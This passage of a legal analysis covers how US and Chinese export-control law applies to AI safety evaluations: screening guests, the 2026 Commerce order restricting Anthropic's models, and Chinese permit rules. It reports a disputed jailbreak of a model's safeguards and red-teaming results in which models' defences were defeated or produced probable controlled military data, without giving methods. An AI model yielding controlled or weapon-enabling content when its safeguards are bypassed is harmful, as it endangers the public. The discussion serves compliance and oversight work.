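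This argument is persuasive for tests that only ask a model questions, though no court or agency has confirmed it. It is much weaker if the evaluator passes a successful transcript to a laboratory that may be connected to a weapons programme. Until BIS gives the confirmation that Bloomfield and colleagues want, a worried company can ask for an advisory opinion on its own plans. A sensible evaluator would also write down the defensive purpose of a test before starting it and limit who can see the results.

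*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a rule proposed by BIS, would extend the limits on US persons' support to cover ordinary military users and intelligence services. As of August 2026, the regulations did not include this change. If BIS adopts it, US persons will have to be more careful about advising Chinese organisations that do defence work, even when sharing only public material.

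### Defense services under the arms regulations

The ITAR separately control help, which they call a "defense service". This includes assisting or training foreign persons in the design, testing or use of a military item, giving them technical data, and training foreign military forces.

An American who helps a foreign defence ministry test the AI that guides a missile is providing a defense service and needs the State Department's approval, even in Britain. The ITAR require approval whether or not the service uses controlled technical data, so the American needs it even if all the advice comes from textbooks. Teaching a foreign civilian institute to test a commercial chatbot is not a defense service, because the chatbot is not a military item.

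The rules on training military forces are less clear. The ITAR's description of military training includes "military advice", so a course for foreign army officers on testing language models might count as military training if it concerned the models' use in combat. An evaluator should get legal advice before agreeing to teach such a course. The State Department's policy is to refuse authorisation for training Chinese officers.

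### Sanctions and the Berman Amendment

Treasury sanctions can restrict dealings with a person even if the information has no ECCN. But the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, stops the President from using the main sanctions laws to block trade in "informational materials" in any format, including books, films and other publications.

The Treasury reads the amendment as protecting only finished work, which would exclude writing a report to order for a sanctioned institute or substantially improving its manuscript. After publishers sued in 2004, the Treasury gave general permission for ordinary publishing work with authors in some embargoed countries, including editing manuscripts and collaborating on them. The amendment also excludes information whose export the government controls for certain reasons, such as stopping the spread of weapons, so it would not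 protect the ten toxin answers.

The United States has no general embargo on China, so this matters mainly when a Chinese colleague or employer is on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organisations whose assets it has blocked. For those listed under some sanctions programmes, BIS also requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR. BIS normally waives this requirement when the Treasury's rules exempt the transaction, but not for anyone who is also on the Entity List.

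### Screening a workshop invitation list

Suppose the Chicago team invites forty people to discuss its toxin evaluation. It can screen them as follows:

1. Ask every guest for their full name (in Chinese characters where relevant), employer, other appointments and funders. Asking everyone the same questions is fairer than questioning only those with Chinese names, and it catches more.
2. Search for each person and organisation in the US government's Consolidated Screening List, a free online tool that combines the main restricted lists. Search for aliases and addresses too. BAAI's entry includes the name Zhiyuan, and Zhipu's includes Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology.
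3. Read the entry for any match, since some cover only specified items. Then check public sources for military, intelligence or weapons work, because many organisations that do such work are on no list.
4. Divide the programme. Anyone who clears sanctions and military-intelligence checks can attend the sessions on published work, while each guest at a closed session needs clearance for the specific material.
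5. Repeat the search a day or two before the event, and keep a record.

A match is only a reason to look further, because many people share names. Addresses can also mislead. BAAI and Zhipu both have listed addresses in neighbouring buildings at 1 Zhongguancun East Road in Beijing, but that does not put an unrelated company nearby on the list.

Some behaviour should make the organisers more careful:

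- A guest won't name an employer, or asks the organisers to use a private email address.
- Someone wants the answer key or full transcripts but shows little interest in how the grading works.
- The guest's organisation has no obvious reason to evaluate AI.
- A guest asks the team to send the files to a third party.

The organisers need to resolve such doubts before they share anything unpublished.

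Screening most often fails because a guest has a second affiliation. A professor may register under an American university and also hold a post at a listed centre, as in the Stanford case that two congressional chairmen raised in 2026. A name badge with only "Chinese Academy of Sciences" on it is also too vague, because some of the academy's institutes are on the Entity List.

A clean search of the Entity List is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search misses organisations whose listing has not yet been published. One of Reuters' sources said that at least 75 Chinese organisations in advanced chips and AI modelling had gone through the committee and were awaiting publication.

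Screening guests, however thorough, does not cover the people they later send material to. If the team shares the unpublished method with a guest from Toronto knowing that the guest will forward it to Zhipu, the team is exporting to Zhipu and needs a licence. If the team has no reason to expect the guest to forward it, the guest is mainly responsible for the transfer, but may not know that American law applies to an email from Canada to Beijing. The team should tell guests which files are unpublished and ask them not to pass those on.

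## Giving foreign evaluators access to a model

Foreign evaluators often want to test a model as well as read about it. Suppose an AI company in San Francisco invites a British government institute to examine a new model before release. The company could send the institute the model's weights, or it could keep the model on its computers and let the institute send prompts and receive text back. Sending the weights, allowing remote access, and returning the model's text each raise a different question under export law.

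| What the evaluator receives | What it consists of | The legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file that lets anyone with enough computing power run the model | Does sending this file to this recipient need a licence? |
| Access | The ability to send prompts to a model that someone else runs | Is letting a person use a model an export at all? |
| Outputs | The model's replies | Does a particular reply contain controlled technology? |

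In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) treats model weights as the actual technology, so sending them to London is an export. The weights are EAR99 now that BIS has removed ECCN 4E091, and the company would not normally need a licence to send them there.

A tester who uses a model through an API, which carries prompts to the model and returns its replies, never receives the weights. Companies had good reason to think that such access was not an export until June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to treat it as one.

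### The order to Anthropic

The department used an is-informed letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the government does not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Public restrictions often followed.

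#### 12 June: the letter

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, then its two newest and most powerful models. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

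Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The stated reason came from other sources. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

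Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. There is not enough public evidence to tell which side was right about the danger.

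Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

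The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns the armed forces of particular countries, while Anthropic needed a licence for every foreign person, including civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify such a broad requirement.

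#### 18 to 23 June: Congress and a customer object

Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports (accounts of deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards) supported the decision, and who had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement. These are good questions for evaluators too, because other people need to be able to check a test result that can lead to every foreign user losing access to a model.

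On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, and that Fable and its replies are "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment protects from some sanctions.

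No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge might well decide there are no controls left to block. That would leave open whether access is an export.

#### 26 and 30 June: the controls end in two steps

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His new letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

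On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced that Fable would be available worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

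#### July: why other departments did not review the order

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the process at a House hearing in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said that BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said that BIS had relied on an evaluation of the risks. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, as the body that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026).

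Kessler's answer works better for section 744.22(b) than for the 2018 statute. Letters under section 744.22(b) may need no outside review. But the House members had pointed out that the statute requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. If Lutnick was relying on the statute, the department still had to explain why it could skip those steps.

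### Whether using a model is an export

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States. The deemed-export rule also counts releases to foreign persons inside the country as exports. A British tester who prompts Fable from London receives neither the weights nor the source code, so this access is an export only if answering the tester's prompts counts as sending or releasing the model.

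#### The case against calling it one

BIS itself weakened that idea in 2016, when it explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* that a foreign person with only "theoretical or potential access" to technology has not received a release, because nothing has been revealed. According to Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*, the State Department took the same view of potential access under the ITAR that September.

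*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, applies the 2016 rule to AI models. It argues that calling a user's exchange with Fable a release of the model is "a considerable stretch" because the user sees only the answer, not the model's weights, architecture or source code.

BIS had also told companies for years that remote use of software is not an export. It published three advisory opinions on cloud computing, in which a customer uses a provider's machines over the internet:

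- In 2009 BIS concluded that the service of providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR.
- A second opinion followed in 2011.
- In 2014 a company asked about an online shop whose customers use programs without downloading them. DeButts (2014) summarised the answer on a technology law blog: letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not export the software to that person.

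All three were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the Anthropic order. In 2016, BIS reinforced them by confirming that the EAR do not control services as such, except for help with weapons and work on items involved in a violation.

Congress apparently reads the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled American technology. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. It was still pending at the end of June.

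BIS's later conduct supports the same conclusion. Its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres requires licences for the chips in them. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as an end-use control on computing hardware. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is itself an export.

#### The comparison with object code

The Harvard Law Review essay also compares model access to sharing compiled object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover. A skilled person can sometimes recover source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of learning about a model from its answers should not make access to the model a release either.

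BIS's exclusion of object code from the deemed-export rule is a good argument when a British tester visits San Francisco, but a weaker one when the tester is in London. The exclusion applies only to that rule, and a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting an item. For the London tester, the simpler and better argument is that neither the weights nor the program has left the United States.

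#### The reply from distillation

The government would most likely reply that access lets foreigners copy the model. In distillation, a group sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted its models' abilities this way. If distillation can reproduce much of what a model does, keeping the weights on an American server gives limited protection.

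This is a serious security problem, but it doesn't show that access is a release. Distillation copies abilities into a different model without revealing the original's weights. It also needs far more answers than most evaluators collect. The Chicago team's 600 exchanges about bread, for example, would not be enough to rebuild a frontier model. A control aimed at distillation would limit the number of queries or name the suspected laboratories, whereas the June order applied even to a foreign person who wanted to ask a single question.

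The government could make a better argument from the definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop software. Answers that a laboratory collects in bulk to train a rival model arguably meet that definition. They would be EAR99, but an is-informed letter can require a licence even for EAR99 items. The export would then be the bulk supply of answers, so the argument would not cover a small test of safeguards.

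Under the present text of the rules, the argument that access is not an export is clearly the stronger one, but it is not strong enough for a company to ignore a letter. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, and most companies facing criminal penalties would do the same.

#### Two weaker ways out

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software, because so many people use its models. This seems wrong for a closed model, because section 734.7 requires that people be able to freely download the program and pass it on. The public can use Fable, but nobody outside Anthropic can do this. The exclusion would apply to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

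The government might instead have used the Treasury's sanctions powers, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia. But those powers come from a different statute, and the Berman Amendment limits them. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### When a model's answer is controlled technology

A different theory avoids the argument about access by focusing on the model's replies, which are information that the user certainly receives. If a reply contains information that a control list covers, the company has released controlled technology, whatever the status of the model. Rozenshtein suggests that the government was worried about such replies, including ones that would help a foreign adversary carry out cyberattacks.

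Just Security argues that existing law clearly supports the theory under both the ITAR and the EAR. This is the best reading of the text, though neither agency has confirmed it.

But the theory does not justify the June order. Lutnick named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their replies would help someone make. Most replies from a general-purpose model do not concern anything on a control list, and many that do could still go to a friendly country without a licence. A control based on outputs would therefore vary with the subject and the recipient's country, which Lutnick's order did not.

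#### What the Law Reform Institute found

The main public evidence of the problem comes from a Law Reform Institute experiment in which models from four American developers all produced probable ITAR technical data. The specialist who judged the replies had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. The testers did not try to get round any safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more. Just Security cites other research in which professional red-teamers defeated models' defences more than 70% of the time.

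A specialist's opinion that information is probably controlled is not a State Department ruling. The institute's secrecy about the categories sensibly avoids helping people evade the rules, but it also prevents others from repeating the work. The tests covered military items, so they provide little evidence about the biological and cyber entries on the Commerce list, which matter more to most evaluators.

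Still, the result is enough to affect how a company plans a test. A team that looks for dangerous answers with the safeguards off should expect to find some that the public would not normally see.

#### Why a private answer is not published

Even when a model is public, each reply goes to one user, so the reply does not count as published under section 734.7, let alone as public domain under the ITAR.

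A reply that only repeats a published paper is different, because its information already counts as published under the EAR. Replies are more difficult when the model combines scattered public facts into a working procedure that appears nowhere else. A tester would need a specialist to establish that the procedure is new, and the specialist might take hours to check a reply that the model wrote in seconds.

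University researchers can also argue that the model's replies arise during fundamental research. If a British team is doing open research and is free to publish every transcript, the replies should be outside the EAR on this basis. A confidentiality agreement covering the replies would rule this argument out. BIS has not said whether the argument also protects the company that runs the model.

#### Who would be the exporter

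The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item. Just Security concludes that, for a closed model, the exporter is most defensibly the company that developed and deployed it, since that company decides who gets an account and which safeguards apply. Civil liability under export law does not depend on fault, so the company could still be liable even if a user had tricked the model.

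BIS's 2016 rule offers a counterargument. Under the rule, a person who uses a password to take technology from a database causes the release, and an unwitting owner is not responsible for the theft if someone hacks the database. By analogy, a foreign user who breaks a model's safeguards might be responsible for what the model then produces. The analogy isn't exact, because the database already contained the controlled information, while the model may have created it.

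The analogy gives the company little help in an evaluation. BIS said that an owner may still be liable if it knew that someone would take the technology without a required licence. A company can hardly claim ignorance if it invites foreign testers to extract dangerous information and switches off the safeguards to help them. The testers may also be responsible, because under the 2016 rule a person can cause a release to themselves without knowing that the technology is controlled.

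A company can ask a dozen invited testers for their nationalities and employers before giving them accounts, whereas it usually can't tell where an anonymous customer comes from. Once it knows the testers' backgrounds, it can let a British team test biological questions and keep the military ones for US persons.

### How foreign testers can lose access

The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release. After the June order, Anthropic needed a licence to let the institute use the model. The 26 June authorisation apparently did not cover the institute, since Anthropic described the approved organisations as American.

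This was a poor moment to exclude foreign testers, because the government and Anthropic were arguing about how serious a jailbreak was, and the British team had recent experience attacking the same safeguards. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and the order carried the same risk for two weeks.

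The shutdown lasted 18 days, by the count of Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. That is long enough to ruin an evaluation with a three-week schedule. A foreign team can limit the damage in several ways:

- It can run the most important tests first.
- It can save transcripts, settings and model version numbers every day, within whatever confidentiality terms it has accepted.
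- It can agree in advance on an American partner who could finish the tests.
- It can include an open-weight model in the study, since nobody can switch off a copy that the team already has.

If another order like the one in June arrived, an American partner could still run the remaining questions and report an overall score, because a score doesn't let anyone use the model. But if the partner entered prompts for the evaluators in London and sent back each reply, BIS might regard this as giving them access through a go-between. The partner should ask BIS before relaying prompts and replies.

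### What a letter about evaluation material could reach

BIS could write a similar letter about an evaluation itself. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, including unpublished EAR99 methods and code that a team can normally send abroad freely. No such letter about evaluation material is publicly known, but the government keeps is-informed letters private.

| Material | Could BIS require a licence for it by letter? |
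|---|---|
| Unpublished method, test code or answer key | Yes, unless fundamental research protects it |
| Transcripts that a company has decided to keep private | Yes, if they contain technology |
| Weights that a company keeps private | Yes |
| A foreign tester's use of a model through an API | The department did this in June 2026, on doubtful legal grounds |
| An overall score | Probably not |
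| A published paper or question set | No |
| Results of fundamental research that the team is free to publish | No |
| Weights that anyone can download | No |

BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk that the material would reach a military-intelligence user. That finding would be hard to justify for a test of baking knowledge, but more plausible for private code that makes models write exploits or transcripts showing how to get past a frontier model's safeguards.

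BIS's rules on the scope of the EAR exclude published information and fundamental research, so a letter issued under the EAR can't restrict them. This gives a team that wants to protect its foreign collaboration another reason to publish its harmless methods early. Once BIS has written to the team about an unpublished method, posting the method online to avoid the letter's restrictions would be risky, and the team should talk to a lawyer first.

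### Foreign testers in the voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

It is not publicly known whether a foreign institute can be a trusted partner, or whether a developer needs the government's agreement before inviting one to test a model. The early cases suggest that officials expect a say in who gets access. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes these partners as government-approved. Foreign employees of the organisations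 approved for Mythos 5 could use that model, so nationality alone did not exclude them.

The framework is also less voluntary than its name suggests. When Kessler was asked in July what would bring the next developer forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that wants to avoid an is-informed letter may prefer to exclude foreign testers until after release, even if no rule requires it.

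A published rule would be easier to follow. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models of concern in the 0Y521 series, a holding category on the control list for items it has not finished classifying. BIS would then have to state which technical features bring a model under control, and a British institute could check before a test whether the developer needed a licence to let the institute take part.

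## Sending evaluation knowledge out of China: export lists and permits

A laboratory in Shanghai that wants to send its test methods to Chicago must comply with Chinese export law, regardless of what American law allows. China controls technology exports under two separate sets of rules, so the laboratory has to work out which set covers each part of the evaluation.

### Two sets of rules

The older set of rules covers technology in general and is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology import and export. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish the Chinese technology catalogue, which lists technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Exporting a restricted technology requires a permit. Technology outside the catalogue can be exported without this permit, but the exporter must register the contract, according to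 JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency.

The newer set of rules is about national security and weapons proliferation. It consists of the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, and regulations on dual-use items, in force since December 2024. Under these rules, MOFCOM keeps a dual-use list that resembles BIS's control list, including in the format of its codes.

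| | Technology catalogue | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an export | Moving technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, including know-how and technical services | Moving an item out of China, or a Chinese citizen or organisation providing it to a foreign person |
| Giving technology to a foreigner inside China | Not an export, on the wording of the definition | An export |
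| Who decides on permits | Provincial commerce and science departments | MOFCOM |
| Unlisted technology | Free to export | Free to export, unless MOFCOM imposes a temporary control or the exporter knows of certain dangerous uses |

No technology should need both a dual-use permit and a permit under the catalogue of restricted technologies. When the ministries last revised the catalogue, they stated in MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025) that dual-use technologies come under export control. JETRO takes this to mean that a dual-use permit is enough.

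The dual-use definition works like the American deemed-export rule, but it also applies to Chinese citizens abroad. A Chinese researcher in Chicago who explains a listed technique to an American colleague in the same office may be exporting it under Chinese law.

MOFCOM gave its fullest account of "providing" technology in *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), a decision on rare-earth technology better known as Announcement 62. "Providing" covers exchanges, gifts, exhibitions, testing, teaching, joint research, employment and consultancy, in China or abroad. An exporter who wants to share the technology with a foreigner inside China has to report that person's nationality, past countries of residence and any military connections. If the recipient travels to a third country while the permit is valid, the exporter has to apply again.

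Announcement 62 covers only rare earths. A rare-earth exporter would need to check whether it is still in force, because China suspended a number of its export controls in November 2025 (listed in Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*). But the ministry still seems to favor this broad reading. In June 2026 it named almost the same routes in a scheme for reporting illegal exports of strategic minerals and related technology, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. The ministry would probably apply the same reading to a joint AI evaluation involving a listed technology.

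### Catalogue entries that could cover an evaluation

The catalogue in force dates from July 2025. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, the first two digits of an entry's code give the year it joined the catalogue, and the final letter is X for restricted technologies or J for prohibited ones. For example, 206404X is a restricted technology added in 2020.

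The catalogue has no entry for AI evaluations or for language models as such. Three restricted entries come close enough to matter.

| Entry | Evaluation parts that plausibly fall inside | Parts that probably fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| 206404X, "information countermeasure technology", including finding vulnerabilities and writing and injecting malicious code | Test code built to make models find unknown flaws; transcripts that teach a repeatable way of finding them or of writing malicious code | Scores; a finding that a model broke into a test network; questions about old, public flaws |
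| 206402X, "high-performance detection technology", including analysing unknown attacks and generating threat intelligence | A private detector for new kinds of attack; transcripts in which a defensive agent works out how an unknown attack operates | Scores; general questions about known attacks |
| 086501X, "information processing technology", including Chinese-language AI interfaces, automated exam grading and personalised recommendation | A grader specially trained to mark Chinese essays; details of how a recommendation system predicts what users want | Most Chinese question sets; graders that work in any language; scores |

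The two cyber entries are hard to apply because most of their items are only names. One item reads, in full, "Vulnerability discovery and mining technology", with no performance threshold. The catalogue also has no general test, like BIS's "peculiarly responsible" standard, to separate the few sensitive steps from ordinary programming skill. A cautious lawyer could apply the vulnerability item to almost any security-testing tool.

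China's export list covers technology for finding flaws, while American law classifies an AI agent's account of finding a flaw as EAR99. A Shanghai team may therefore need a permit to send pages of a transcript that its American colleagues could send freely. The team could argue that a description of one flaw is only a result of discovery technology, but that argument is weaker if the transcript shows a search technique that works on other software. China's separate rules on reporting vulnerabilities may also restrict what the team can tell a foreigner.

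The information processing entry's items on speech, AI interfaces and exam grading cover only technology specialised for Chinese or for the languages of China's ethnic minorities. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese lawyer's analysis of the Manus case, warns against reading the entry as a control on all AI technology.

Chinese evaluations often use exam questions, so the grading item is relevant to them. A program that compares multiple-choice answers with a key is not specialised, whatever language the questions are in. A general-purpose model that grades Chinese replies is probably outside the item too, because it could grade English ones equally well. But a model that a company has trained for years to mark Chinese school essays fits the item's wording closely, and the company would need a permit to send it abroad as part of a test.

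The catalogue's item on recommendation technology is not limited to particular languages. It covers technology like TikTok's system for choosing videos, including methods for learning a user's preferences in real time. If a foreign team testing whether such a system manipulates people asked how it works internally, the answer could be restricted. An older item covers samples of handwritten Chinese characters for character-recognition methods. It could apply to a private set of such images used to test a vision model, though the catalogue rarely covers test questions themselves.

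One entry, 086301J, prohibits the export of security technology, including threat detection, that involves state secrets and is used by Chinese government, finance, industry or research bodies. If a test of an AI system protecting a ministry's network revealed such technology, no permit could make exporting it lawful.

### What is on the dual-use list

The ten withheld answers on making a toxin would fall under the dual-use rules. Entry 1E301 of MOFCOM's official list, *中华人民共和国两用物项出口管制清单*, covers technology for developing, producing or using listed pathogens and toxins, and entry 1E302 covers the same for listed chemicals. Technology means the "special" information and knowledge needed for these purposes, and it can be transferred through training and advice. A Shanghai team could reasonably leave out the forty answers on ordinary laboratory practice, since they contain no "special" knowledge.

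The list has no equivalent of BIS's entries on intrusion software. Its information security section mainly covers encryption, but it also includes equipment for breaking or bypassing encryption, and related software and technology. If a model under test invented a new way to break a cipher and built a tool to do it, the transcript might fall under entry 5E002.

The 2026 additions make little difference to AI testing. China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* compares the 2025 and 2026 editions of the annual licensing catalogue that accompanies the list. The number of controlled items rose from about 762 to about 846. The new items include metals such as indium and tungsten alloys, technology for producing some of those metals, and ingredients for illegal drugs. None of the new items concerns AI, and the entries on pathogens changed only slightly.

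Export restrictions also depend on the recipient. MOFCOM keeps an Export Control Entity List and added 14 European organisations to it on 24 July 2026. CMS reports that some are universities and research institutes. Chinese exporters may not send listed organisations dual-use items without special approval, and foreigners may not transfer Chinese-origin dual-use items to them. The list restricts only dual-use items, so a listed European university could still receive a Chinese team's ordinary test code. BIS's Entity List, by contrast, can also block an EAR99 method.

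### Applying for a permit

Suppose the Shanghai team has written test code that makes models search software for unknown flaws, and a laboratory in California wants a copy. If the code is restricted under 206404X, the procedure that JETRO describes has four steps:

1. The team applies to the provincial-level commerce department for a letter of intent. Officials review both the trade side and the technology, and have 30 working days from receiving the documents.
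2. Once it has the letter, the team signs a contract with the Californian laboratory.
3. The team applies for the permit itself. Across the procedure it has to supply an application form, the contract with a Chinese translation, a list of the technical documents, and proof of each party's legal status. Officials have 15 working days to decide on the permit.
4. The team sends what the contract covers. If the main terms change, it has to apply again.

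Technology that counts as a state secret needs secrecy approval too.

The two reviews can take up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, plus the time spent agreeing the contract. That is close to BIS's average in 2025, but the Chinese figure is a legal limit, and MOFCOM publishes nothing that shows whether officials meet it.

The permit criteria suit commercial sales better than scientific exchange. Officials consider whether the export would endanger national security and whether it would help Chinese exports, economic growth and technical progress. A team that gives its code away to improve AI safety would have to argue mainly that doing so helps technical progress. Tying a permit to one contract is also awkward because the content of transcripts is unpredictable.

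An exporter applies for a dual-use permit through MOFCOM's online system and the provincial department, and must document who will use the item and for what. MOFCOM normally has 45 working days to decide, but this limit does not apply when it refers a case with a major effect on national security to the State Council, China's cabinet. A single permit lasts up to a year and a general permit up to three, so a general permit would be more useful for a long collaboration.

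The fine for exporting a listed dual-use item without a permit is five to ten times the sum involved if that sum is at least 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), and between 500,000 and 3 million yuan if it is smaller. A researcher who shares a toxin protocol for free could therefore still face a large fine, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

Exporting a technology that the catalogue lists as restricted without a permit can be a crime. In lesser cases, MOFCOM can issue a warning, confiscate the proceeds or impose a fine. JETRO's December 2025 guide describes these penalties, but the revised Foreign Trade Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国对外贸易法*, 2025) took effect on 1 March 2026, so a team should check the new text before relying on the guide.

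### The draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed the first changes to the catalogue since July 2025. The changes would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The comment period closed on 15 November, and the July 2025 catalogue applies until the ministries publish a final version.

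The draft would put 14 technologies in the prohibited part of the export list and 26 in the restricted part (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The prohibited technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for defence or critical information infrastructure. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could become restricted (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

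Under the capability test, if a Chinese company's own evaluations show that its model leads the world at a listed task, the scores may be evidence that it needs a permit to send the model abroad. Companies would then have a reason to avoid running such evaluations or to keep the results quiet. The ministries could reduce this problem by naming the benchmarks and scores that count.

The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A British institute could therefore still send prompts to a Chinese company's model in Beijing, but the company might need a permit to install the same model in London. The American position is less clear, since the Commerce Department treated access itself as an export when it wrote to Anthropic in June.

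The cyber and biology additions could affect evaluation work. MOFCOM justified the AI controls partly by citing the danger of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, so the final list may well cover code that evaluators use to test for that ability. The biomedical additions include technology related to pathogenic microorganisms.

Part of the change may already apply. Xinhua reports that, alongside the draft, the ministry is introducing registration before export for these technologies, and EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) gives 16 October as the start date for some transfers. A team planning to export anything the draft covers should ask its local commerce department about registration now.

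### Exclusions for public information and basic research

China does have exclusions like the American ones, but they are narrower. The notes to MOFCOM's dual-use list exempt three kinds of technology:

- information in the public domain
- technology in basic scientific research
- knowledge necessary for an ordinary patent application.

Technology is in the public domain if it is already in open use, with no restrictions on its wider use. Copyright alone does not take it out of the public domain, so a copyrighted benchmark can qualify. A benchmark probably does not qualify if its users must promise not to repost the questions.

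The exemption for basic research will not help most evaluators. The notes define basic research as experimental or theoretical work that seeks new knowledge about fundamental principles and has essentially no specific practical aim. A study of how language models store facts might qualify. A test of whether a model can help someone make a toxin has a specific practical aim, and it would not qualify merely because a university runs it. The American exclusion also covers applied research.

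Neither exemption covers a draft awaiting publication. If the Shanghai team emailed a co-author in Chicago a paper containing listed toxin technology, the plan to publish would not exempt it, because the information would not yet be public.

Publishing the paper first might be worse. In Announcement 62, MOFCOM repeated the three exemptions and added that anyone who discloses controlled, non-public technology to the public without permission faces penalties under the Export Control Law. Under the EAR, by contrast, posting such information removes it from export control.

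The penalty in that announcement applies to rare-earth technology, and the notes to the general list have no such sentence. But the Export Control Law covers providing a listed item to foreign persons, and they can access anything on a public website. A Chinese team should assume that it needs a permit to post listed toxin technology.

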